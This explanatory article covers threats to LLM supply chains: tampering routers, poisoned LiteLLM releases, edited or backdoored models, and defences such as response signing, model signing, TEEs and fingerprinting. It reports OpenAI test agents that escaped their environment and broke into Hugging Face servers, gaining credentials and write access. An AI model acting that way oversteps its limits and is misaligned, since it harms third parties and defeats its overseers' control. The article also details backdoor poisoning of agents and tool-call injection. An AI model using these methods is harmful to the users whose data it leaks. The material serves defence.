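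### Honest routers with bad suppliers

A router can expose its customers to harm even if its operator is well-intentioned, because the operator may buy access from a dishonest supplier. Liu and colleagues tested this by posing as such a supplier.

First, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers' traffic through the key included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the key had been picked up by a router operator, an unrelated third party or someone further along a chain. In each case, though, people's work was passing through an account owned by someone they didn't know.

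The researchers then set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts. Other people's services also sent about two billion tokens of real traffic through them, from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines. These sessions exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of them, the agent was set to run commands without asking anyone, so a malicious relay operator could have changed a command and the agent would have run it.

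The decoy result is more worrying than the nine malicious routers, because vetting can catch a dishonest operator but won't reveal where an honest one gets its cheap capacity.

### Fake addresses

An impostor can also answer in the provider's place, rather than sit between the user and the provider. Security Arsenal describes a decoy endpoint set up by a researcher. Other people found it by scanning the internet, relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free services. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history, a list of files and a full list of the tools it could run. The account is undated and gives few details, but it fits what happened to Liu and colleagues' decoys.

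A client normally reads its endpoint's address from a setting. Anyone who can change that setting, by using malware or by persuading the user to copy a configuration, can send the client to their own server. The TLS check does not detect the switch, because the client compares the certificate with the name in the setting, which the attacker chose.

The same redirection can happen at the router, where the user can't see the setting. In August 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, a router program, published an advisory about a flaw, CVE-2026-84377. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that any logged-in user of a shared LiteLLM installation could make it send a request to a server they chose, along with the organization's secret keys for its model providers. LiteLLM had blocked a list of dangerous parameters, but the list was incomplete and the program didn't check nested fields.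 A thief with those keys can run up the organization's bill or resell its access, which is one way leaked keys reach the router market.

### Two poisoned releases of LiteLLM

An organization that distrusts commercial routers can run its own, but then it depends on whoever writes the software. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of the router software LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

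Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a security tool that checks software for known weaknesses. The attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier, and LiteLLM's automated build system ran it without specifying a version. The tampered scanner stole LiteLLM's token for uploading to PyPI, and the attackers used it to publish under LiteLLM's name.

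The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a look-alike domain that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that a researcher at the company FutureSearch discovered the code after it severely disrupted his machine. Users who then checked the official channel found no confirmation. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the project owner's account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

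The attack on LiteLLM did a lot of damage in forty minutes. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). LiteLLM's notice describes theft and doesn't mention altered answers. However, the attackers had placed code inside the gateway program itself, where it could have rewritten any tool call that passed through. Liu and colleagues therefore cite the incident as a large-scale example of the injection attack they describe.

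LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run packages that many organizations install, but it was compromised again on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. A customer who checked the image's signature would presumably have found it valid, because the genuine pipeline had applied it. The March compromise had not affected users of the official Docker image, but this time the images tagged "latest" delivered the malicious build for over two and a half hours.

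LiteLLM first said that the attacker had used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change and start the release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the records. It later called parts of this explanation inaccurate or incomplete. If the attacker did control both of the first two accounts, requiring a second person's approval could not stop the release, because the attacker could act as both people.

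### What customers can do alone

Connecting directly to the provider is the surest protection, because it removes the router and any intermediaries behind it. For people who can't do that, Liu and colleagues tested three measures that don't require a provider's help.

A *policy gate* lets the agent download only from approved domains and install only approved packages. *Anomaly screening* scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky commands or random-looking text. An *append-only log* stores every request and response so that nobody can edit them later unnoticed.

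| Measure | Plain injection | Swapped software package | Injection on a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The figures come from synthetic samples generated by the researchers' own scripts, and the gate's perfect score depends on those samples. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and kept the malicious code on an approved domain, the attack got through every time. The gate is still worth having, because an attacker who targets thousands of strangers won't know each one's approved list. The list of approved packages matters as much as the list of approved domains, because a malicious package with a misspelled name can be hosted on the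 same trusted site as the real one.

Anomaly screening looks less useful when you count its false alarms. If one tool call in a thousand were malicious, screening would raise about 75 false alarms for every attack it caught, and most people would soon stop reading them. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages. After an incident, investigators can use the log to find which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials need replacing, but the log doesn't prevent attacks.

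In the July study, an approved list and a second model that reviews each response both reduced the risk without removing it. All these measures check whether a command looks dangerous, but none can show whether the model wrote it. They can therefore miss a change that looks harmless, such as a calendar entry set to 16:00.

### What a provider's signature would settle

Users lack a way to check an answer against what the provider sent, and a digital signature can give them one. Liu and colleagues propose a signature modelled on DKIM, the system mail servers use to sign outgoing email so that recipients can detect changes made in transit.

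In a simple version, the client sends its request $q$ with a *nonce* $n$, a random number that it uses only once. The provider computes the answer $a$ with the model named $m$ and returns the answer together with

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(q),\, H(a),\, m,\, n\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $sk$ is the provider's private key. The client has the matching public key from a safe source. It verifies the signature, computes both digests for itself and compares the model name and the nonce with its own. Only then does the agent act.

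| What the router does | Why the client refuses the answer |
|---|---|
| Changes 15:00 to 16:00 in the tool call | The digest of the answer doesn't match |
| Adds hidden instructions to the request | The provider signed the digest of a different request |
| Orders a cheaper model from the same provider | The signed model name is wrong |
| Sends an old signed answer to the same question | The nonce is wrong |
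| Answers with a model of its own | It can't produce the provider's signature |
| Removes the signature | The client accepts only signed answers |

The client must enforce the rule in the last row. Otherwise, a router could strip the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't offer one.

Long answers usually arrive in pieces, and an agent may want to check them before the end. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, handles this with a chain of digests. The chain starts from a digest of the request, and each new value is the hash of the previous value and the next piece:

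$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, \mathrm{piece}_i).$$

A router that drops, reorders or changes a piece of the answer alters every later value in the chain, so the provider's signature on the last value no longer matches. If the router cuts the answer short, the final signature is missing.

None of this stops the provider from cheating. It holds the private key and fills in the name $m$ itself, so it can run a small model, sign the name of a large one and pass every check in the table. It can also add a hidden system prompt after computing $H(q)$. Guan says the scheme doesn't prove which weights ran or that the signer was honest. The signature would still have some value if a customer later proved the substitution by other means, because the customer would hold a false statement signed by the provider.

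A signature also doesn't protect secrets in the request, because the router reads the request before the provider signs anything. Signatures would not have stopped the 17 routers that used planted credentials.

Honest routers change messages all the time, which makes it hard to use signatures to detect tampering. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, for example, LiteLLM moved certain instructions to a different field in requests that Claude Code sent through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers stayed correct, but some customers' daily bills doubled or tripled because the provider could no longer reuse earlier work. A strict signature check on the requests would have rejected all this traffic.

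Luo and colleagues avoid the problem with sign-c, a system that signs only the part of the response that the agent executes, in a standard form that harmless reformatting doesn't change. In tests on the router program New API, it rejected every tampered response and no legitimate one, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The signature doesn't cover prose, so it would protect the calendar entry but not a chatbot's advice on a dose of medicine. Guan's design covers the whole answer and has trusted routers sign a receipt for each change they make, so the client has to trust more parties and manage more keys.

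Some routers' main service is choosing the model and rewriting the prompt, and they treat their method as a trade secret. *VeriRouter* (2026) proposes that such a router publish a commitment to its private data and that providers sign their responses. The client can then check that the named model produced the answer from some permitted version of the request, without learning which version. This scheme also assumes that the providers are honest.

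Signing adds little overhead, so the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt it. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that had done so by April 2026, and they found no signing mechanism in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The July study was still calling for such a mechanism, and in November Wu and colleagues wrote that signing would need a provider's support. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing web messages, but Luo and colleagues object that its signatures would become invalid when a router reformats a tool call and that a router could silently remove them.

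OpenAI's API can return some items encrypted, such as the model's reasoning, and the client sends them back with the next request. LiteLLM found in February 2026 that OpenAI rejects these items if they come back under another organization's key. But OpenAI does the checking, so the client can't use this check to detect whether a router changed the answer.

### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues assume that providers won't cooperate soon. Their system, AEGIS, prevents the router's operator from reading the traffic. The part of the router that handles messages runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The customer's encrypted connection ends there, and a second one runs from there to the provider. Before sending anything, a small program on the customer's computer checks the hardware's attestation of the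 software running in the TEE.

The operator can still choose which of its accounts to use, count tokens and send bills, but it sees the messages only in encrypted form, so it can't alter a tool call or scan for passwords. It also can't divert a request to a fake endpoint, because the approved destinations are part of the software that the customer has checked. In Xie and colleagues' tests, all four attacks that Liu and colleagues describe worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS delayed each request by about six milliseconds.

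AEGIS protects secrets in the request, which a provider's signature can't do, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. But the customer has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the code inside the TEE. Xie and colleagues kept that code to 851 lines so that customers could have it audited, if necessary by their own coding agents. In a trial with ten planted faults, one agent found all ten but another missed two, and a dishonest operator would need only one missed fault to cheat.

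The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design doesn't defend against physical attacks on the processor or attempts to infer its secrets from side effects such as timing. The main limitation is that the operator must choose to adopt the design. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that any workable solution must serve the interests of users, router operators and providers alike. An operator that makes money by selling its customers' conversations has a financial reason not to adopt the design, and will lose business only if customers refuse to use routers they can't check.

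## How can the model itself be altered, and what does signing it prevent?

Even an honest router may deliver output from a model that someone has tampered with. The model's weights usually pass from the publisher to a public hub, then to the provider's storage and into a server's memory, where the provider adds a system prompt. An attacker can tamper with the model at any of these points, often without the provider noticing.

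### Altered copies and recycled names

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security published a demonstration called *PoisonGPT*. It took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The editing method, ROME, changes one layer's weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + uv^\top.$$

For an internal input $k$, the layer's output changes by $u(v^\top k)$. The method sets $v$ so that this change is large when $k$ represents the first man on the Moon and close to zero for most other subjects. The edit therefore left the rest of the model's knowledge almost intact, and accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, changed by only 0.1%.

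Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI". The company was promoting its own tool for tracing where models come from, so it had a reason to alarm people. But the trick needed no special access and relied only on users not noticing the missing letter.

Users can also get the wrong model even when they spell the name correctly. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) point out that when a model's author deletes their account, anyone can register that account name. Software that requests the old model then receives whatever the new owner has uploaded under the same title.

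If the author deletes the account without transferring the model, downloads fail until someone else registers the name, and users may notice. The risk is greater if the author first transfers the model to another organization, perhaps after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and downloads keep working. If the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. Users see no interruption, so they have no reason to check.

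Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned author names, uploaded a model with hidden code under it, and gained access to the environment that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment, but the researchers warn that the general risk remains.

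Their main remedy is to request a specific *commit*, an identifier that the version-control system Git computes from a repository's contents. A stranger who copies the name can't copy the identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model.

### Tampering in storage

Even if a provider downloads the right files, an attacker can replace them before they are loaded. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python software that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the developer didn't choose a storage location, the software generated a predictable name for one and didn't check who owned the location with that name. An attacker who already owned it could intercept the upload and replace the model.

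According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. Google has fixed the flaw, and Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. The "pickle" in the title is a Python file format that can carry executable code as well as weights, so an altered file can compromise the server as soon as the server loads it.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same worry about the hub itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents escaped their test environment. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, gained administrator access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent had also found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. Dubach,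 in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents obtained write permissions on source-code repositories.

Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. In a later account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company said more firmly that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the tests they were trying to solve, and that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

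These statements are reassuring, and the agents were looking for test solutions, not other people's models. But the disclosure doesn't explain how Hugging Face checked the models, so users have to trust the company that was broken into. If the publishers had signed their models with keys kept elsewhere, users could have checked the models themselves.

### Bits that flip in memory

Once a server has loaded the weights, checking the files no longer helps, because the server runs the model from the copy in memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can damage this copy without permission to write to it. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some rows of a memory chip disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. Researchers had known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for a decade, but GPUs, the processors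 that run most large models, had seemed harder to attack.

Changing one bit of a model's weights can sharply reduce its accuracy. The usual 16-bit format represents a weight of 0.7364 as about $1.473 \times 2^{-1}$. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about $1.473 \times 2^{15}$, or 48,000. On an Nvidia A6000 card, a single flip of this kind reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

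The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when cloud customers share a card. The team saw no bit flips on the A100, a card common in data centres. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, though it slows models on the A6000 by up to 10%. An operator would also soon notice the damage, because the altered model gets nearly everything wrong. These results suggest that language models in large data centres could be at risk, but they don't demonstrate it.

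### An unauthorized change to Grok's instructions

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed model to alter because it is ordinary text. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

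xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process. It did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

According to xAI, nobody changed the weights, so a digest of them would have matched throughout. Users noticed the new instruction because it was clumsy enough to surface in unrelated conversations. An instruction to favour one company's products in recommendations could have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders criticize it, but they still can't tell whether the model receives the published text.

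### Backdoors

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the right question. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define this for an agent that receives an observation $o$, such as a web page or a tool's output, and chooses an action:

$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if the trigger } t \text{ is in } o, \\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

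Here $\pi^{*}$ is the agent's normal behaviour and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the malicious one. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger $t$ sees only the normal behaviour. A trigger of four arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible values, far too many to try.

Boisvert and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to handle customer requests for a shop, using about 4,000 records of successfully completed tasks. In some of these records they inserted a trigger, followed by an action that sent customer information to an outside server.

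| Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Triggered tasks in which the agent leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.68% |

The poisoned agents completed the shop's ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones, so a performance test would not have exposed them. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion weights, were just as vulnerable to 200 poisoned examples. The smallest version, with three billion weights, leaked data in 47% of triggered tasks.

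A developer who downloads such a model may not be able to remove the backdoor with further training. In the experiments, agents trained on up to 5,000 clean examples still leaked data in over 90% of triggered tasks. Malicious examples made up half of the starting models' data in this test, so a backdoor trained with a smaller share might be easier to remove. But when the agent with 5% poisoned data was rewarded for completing tasks, its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its leak rate only went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could leak data and still finish its task, so the reward didn't penalize the leak. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites another attack, NeuroStrike, that survives training on human feedback.

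Screening the shop's training data with four safety models worked little better. The most sensitive one flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples but 51.8% of the harmless ones, largely because shop records contain addresses and card numbers. A defence based on changes in the weights caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of normal tasks.

The attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks using websites and tools, then train a smaller model on recordings of its work. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the output of one tool. The teacher obeyed them, and the smaller model learned to do the same from the recordings. The hidden instructions worked on the smaller model in 17% of tasks before training and in all of them afterwards. These are laboratory backdoors, so they don't show how many published models contain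 one.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no practical test can find every backdoor. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

The first construction hides a signature check inside the model. The check tests whether minor details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, encode a message with a valid digital signature. If they do, the model reverses its decision. The attacker, who holds the private key, can turn any rejection into an approval by adjusting those details. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

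This works for any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. It applies to a tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Someone who inspected the program might well find the signature check.

In the second construction, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This result needs a stronger assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. It also covers only a simple kind of model, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a specially chosen distribution that looks random to everyone else.

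The two theorems rule out a general guarantee that testing will expose any backdoor, though neither shows that someone could hide one this well in the weights of a modern language model. It therefore matters where a model came from and who could have changed it.

### How model signing works

Model signing gives users a way to check the origin of a model's files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a standard method for it, which can use the free signing service Sigstore. A publisher and a user go through these steps:

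1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list, $L = \{(f_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (f_n, H(f_n))\}$. Changing, adding or removing a file makes the list wrong.
3. The publisher signs the list. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that connects a new public key to that account for ten minutes. The publisher signs and throws the private key away, so there is no long-lived key to steal.
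4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. It then checks the signature, the log entry and whether the account in the certificate belongs to the expected publisher.

The log shows that the publisher signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. It also lets publishers look for signatures in their name that they never made. To make the log hard to falsify, Sigstore arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest remains:

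$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}},\, h_{\text{right}}).$$

Changing any earlier entry would change that final digest. A user can confirm that an entry is in the log by recomputing the path from the entry to the top, which takes about $\log_2 N$ digests for $N$ entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte.

Nvidia began signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue in March 2025. OpenSSF, after work with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of its signing software that April and introduced a specification for the signature format in June. But a signature is useful only if the software that loads the model requires one, and checking was far from routine. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano's remedies for reused names were requesting a fixed commit, keeping a private copy and scanning code for risky names, with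 no mention of signatures.

Many people download a quantized or otherwise converted copy of a model, often from a volunteer. The conversion changes the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches them. The volunteer can sign the copy, but users then learn only that it came from the volunteer.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that someone with control of the publisher's account or key signed this list, and that the files still match it. How much that helps depends on where the tampering happens.

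| Tampering | Does checking a signature before loading catch it? |
|---|---|
| Look-alike name, as with PoisonGPT | Yes, if the user's software expects the real publisher; an impostor can validly sign as "EleuterAI" |
| Re-registered author name | Yes, unless the new owner has also taken over the signing account |
| Replacement in storage | Yes, if the server checks the copy it is about to load |
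| Flipped bits in memory | No |
| Changed system prompt | No, unless the prompt is among the signed files and the server enforces it |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | No |

The protection in the second row depends on the publisher keeping control of the account named in the certificate. If that account is an email address and the publisher lets its domain expire, a stranger can buy the domain and might then receive the publisher's email. Users can guard against this by also checking that the model's digest matches that of the version they tested.

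The last row matters most for a careful buyer. A developer who unknowingly trains on 100 poisoned shop records and then signs the result produces a valid signature on a backdoored model. An attacker who takes over the publisher's release process, as happened to LiteLLM, can do the same. The signature still identifies the account responsible and lets investigators find every copy of the bad version. It doesn't show that the model is harmless, because nobody can tell from a list of digests how a model behaves.

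For someone who uses a model over a network, the larger gap is that they never see the signed files. A provider can publish a correctly signed model with 70 billion weights and answer requests with a smaller one. The user needs further evidence, such as a hardware attestation, that the server is running the signed model.

### Checking a model already on a device

Phones and other devices increasingly run small models of their own, and a reseller could replace the model before the customer opens the box. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, check the weights while the model is in use. They put a watermark, a secret string averaging 20 bits, into each of the model's layers. Given a stored test input, a genuine layer produces an output that a secret matrix $WM_i$ converts into the right bits $B_i$. The device's manufacturer adjusts the layer's weights from $M_i$ to $M'_i$ beforehand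 by minimizing

$$|WM_i(M'_i(A_{i-1})) - B_i| + \alpha\,\|M'_i - M_i\|^2,$$

where $A_{i-1}$ is the test input to the layer. The first term makes the bits come out right, and the second keeps the weights close to the originals so that the answers stay good. In tests on six models, the watermark reduced average accuracy by no more than 0.15%.

The check runs in an isolated trusted execution environment. After every 100 tokens the model produces, the check copies a few randomly selected layers into the environment and tests their watermarks. If a single bit is wrong, it stops the model. Checking makes each token take 8 to 9% longer on average, while running the whole model inside the environment made tokens take about five to seven times as long as normal.

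Because the program tests only some layers, an attacker can be lucky. If the model has $N$ layers, the attacker has altered $t$ of them, and each of $r$ rounds tests $k$, the chance of escaping is

$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{N-t}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{r}.$$

Zhang and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. If an attacker alters four layers and each round tests four, the attacker escapes detection for one round 61% of the time and for ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, 0.7% of the time. This example is fairly favorable to their method because it assumes four altered layers, while PoisonGPT's edit changed only one. With one altered layer ($t = 1$), the attacker would escape ten rounds 31% of the time, and it would take 40 rounds to bring that below 1%.

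A watermark is also less strict than a digest, since an altered layer passes if its watermark bits can still be read correctly. Retraining four layers broke the watermark in all four, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test an edit as small as PoisonGPT's. A separate monitor watches for software that modifies the model's memory while the model runs. It would probably miss bits flipped by Rowhammer, because no program writes to the affected memory.

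AttestLLM assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the isolated area and that the operating system is honest. It also serves the manufacturer, whose stated interest is to keep unauthorized models off its hardware. It would block a different model even if the owner installed it deliberately, and the owner can't repeat the check independently because the test inputs and the watermark are secret.

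## Can a model be recognized by its answers?

Someone who reaches a model over a network can only collect its answers, as many as they are willing to pay for. They can't compute a digest of its weights or test its layers for a watermark. Several methods are meant to identify the model from its answers.

### Asking the model who it is

The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models give only a family name and a developer, and that a false name in the system prompt makes even that unreliable. They put their questions to four open models and to 8-bit copies of them, 500 times each, and couldn't use the answers to tell a quantized copy from the original, or a small model from a large one of the same family.

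The disguise occasionally failed. One answer read "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI", although the prompt had told the model the opposite.

A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that named the wrong model or maker without any interference. OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as ChatGPT, Phi-3-mini gave GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. This is usually because developers train models on text generated by other models, most often OpenAI's, and the new model learns to repeat the older one's name. Only one of the models tested, an early Mistral, gave its exact version correctly.

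### Telling models apart by style

Models also differ in how they write. According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. The classifiers were about 98% accurate when the models were unrelated and about 80% accurate when they were different sizes of the same model.

Cai and colleagues tried the same kind of classifier on quantized copies. They generated 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from each version of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, and trained four classifiers to tell the original from its 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. With 2,000 test texts per comparison, guessing would usually score between 48% and 52%, so the classifiers did no better than guessing.

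This result is limited to classifiers that judge one text at a time, but the slight shifts that quantization causes show up only over many answers.

### Fingerprinting with eight questions

To fingerprint models, an auditor chooses some prompts, collects answers from models they trust, and stores a summary of each model's answers. They then send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and compare its answers with the stored summaries. The comparison can *identify* the model by finding the closest stored match, or *verify* a claim by checking whether the answers are close enough to those of the claimed model.

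Pasquini and colleagues formulated what makes a prompt $q$ useful. If $d$ measures how different two answers are, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(M(q),\, M'(q))\big]$$

should be large for two different models $M$ and $M'$, while

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(M_s(q),\, M_{s'}(q))\big]$$

should be small for one model under two configurations $s$ and $s'$, such as different system prompts. They collected about 50 promising prompts, and a search reduced these to the eight that worked best together. The types they considered included questions about the model's creator and training data, harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic wording, and sentences that mix languages. "Who created you?" did well even though the answers were often false, because each model tends to be wrong in its own way.

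Their tool, LLMmap, converts each question and answer into a list of numbers and feeds all eight lists to a small neural network. They trained the network on simulated applications with 60 system prompts and varied sampling settings. One version picks from a fixed list of 42 models and was right over 95% of the time. Another produces a 384-number fingerprint and finds the nearest one in a database, so users can add new models without retraining. LLMmap's inventors built it to help security testers discover which model an application runs, and the CISPA team used it in its audit of shadow APIs.

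LLMmap did worse in later tests by other researchers. When Fang and colleagues added 16 current models to the database, LLMmap matched 5 of the 16 genuine endpoints to the wrong model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on the harder task of matching modified models to the models they came from, and its first choice was right for 5 of 22. Both teams were proposing competing methods, so they had no reason to tune LLMmap to perform well. They also reused a network trained on older models, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, LLMmap's 95% accuracy on the 42 models of 2024 is weak evidence of how well it handles this year's models.

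### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' method, Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), uses obscure numerical facts to tell models apart. Most models know the boiling point of water, so that question doesn't distinguish them. If a fact is too obscure, a model guesses differently each time. KBF uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. One such question for GPT-5.4 is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which the stored answer is 126 °C.

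The auditor first asks the claimed model, through its official endpoint, to propose facts in 15 fields, from chromosome counts to drug half-lives. KBF keeps a question only if the model repeats its answer, within a set tolerance, when asked again at a higher temperature. It usually also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. This left 105 to 681 questions per model.

The auditor then puts the surviving questions to the official endpoint once more, to see how often the genuine model disagrees with itself. From this KBF computes a cautious upper limit $p_0$ on the genuine rate of disagreement. If the suspect endpoint gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ valid answers, KBF reports a different model when

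$$\Pr(X \ge k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0).$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with itself on three of its 224 questions (1.3%). That gives a $p_0$ of about 4.4%, and an endpoint would fail with 16 or more mismatches (7%). Two relays that Fang and colleagues audited had mismatch rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

The method had a perfect record on 16 endpoints. When the team repeated part of the work in September 2026 with 28 endpoints, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, it again rejected no genuine model. Even with no false alarms in 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%. Preparing the questions for a typical flagship model costs a dollar or two, once. After that, an audit cost \$0.67 for Astra and \$0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6.

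KBF assumes a relay that can choose the model, add hidden instructions, change the settings and know how the method works, but can't reliably recognize its questions. A system prompt claiming to be Claude Opus 4.6 didn't disturb the fingerprints of 15 other models. However, an instruction to give approximate answers changed the responses enough to make a genuine Kimi endpoint fail. The method also accepted all nine quantized endpoints tested, so it suits a buyer who wants the right model and doesn't mind reduced precision.

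KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints across eleven relay platforms, and ten of the 12 were sold as Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at 7 of the 10 platforms that offered it, while GPT-5.4 passed everywhere. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and it failed at five of them on the cheaper tier and at one on the more expensive tier. Paying more may therefore help within a single relay, although price did not predict accuracy in the CISPA audit. Fang and colleagues stress that a flag shows only that the answers don't fit the reference.

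### One-word answers

The other recent methods rely on chance. Suppose an auditor asks for a random colour, and two models answer with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Claimed model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.30 |

One "red" is three times as probable from the cheaper model, which is weak evidence because the claimed model also says "red" one time in ten. A "blue" is 1.4 times as probable from the claimed model, and a "green" is worthless. But if the answers are independent, the auditor can multiply the ratios. Ten typical answers from the cheaper model would be five blue, two green and three red, giving

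$$\left(\frac{0.50}{0.70}\right)^{5} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.20}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{0.30}{0.10}\right)^{3} \approx 5.0.$$

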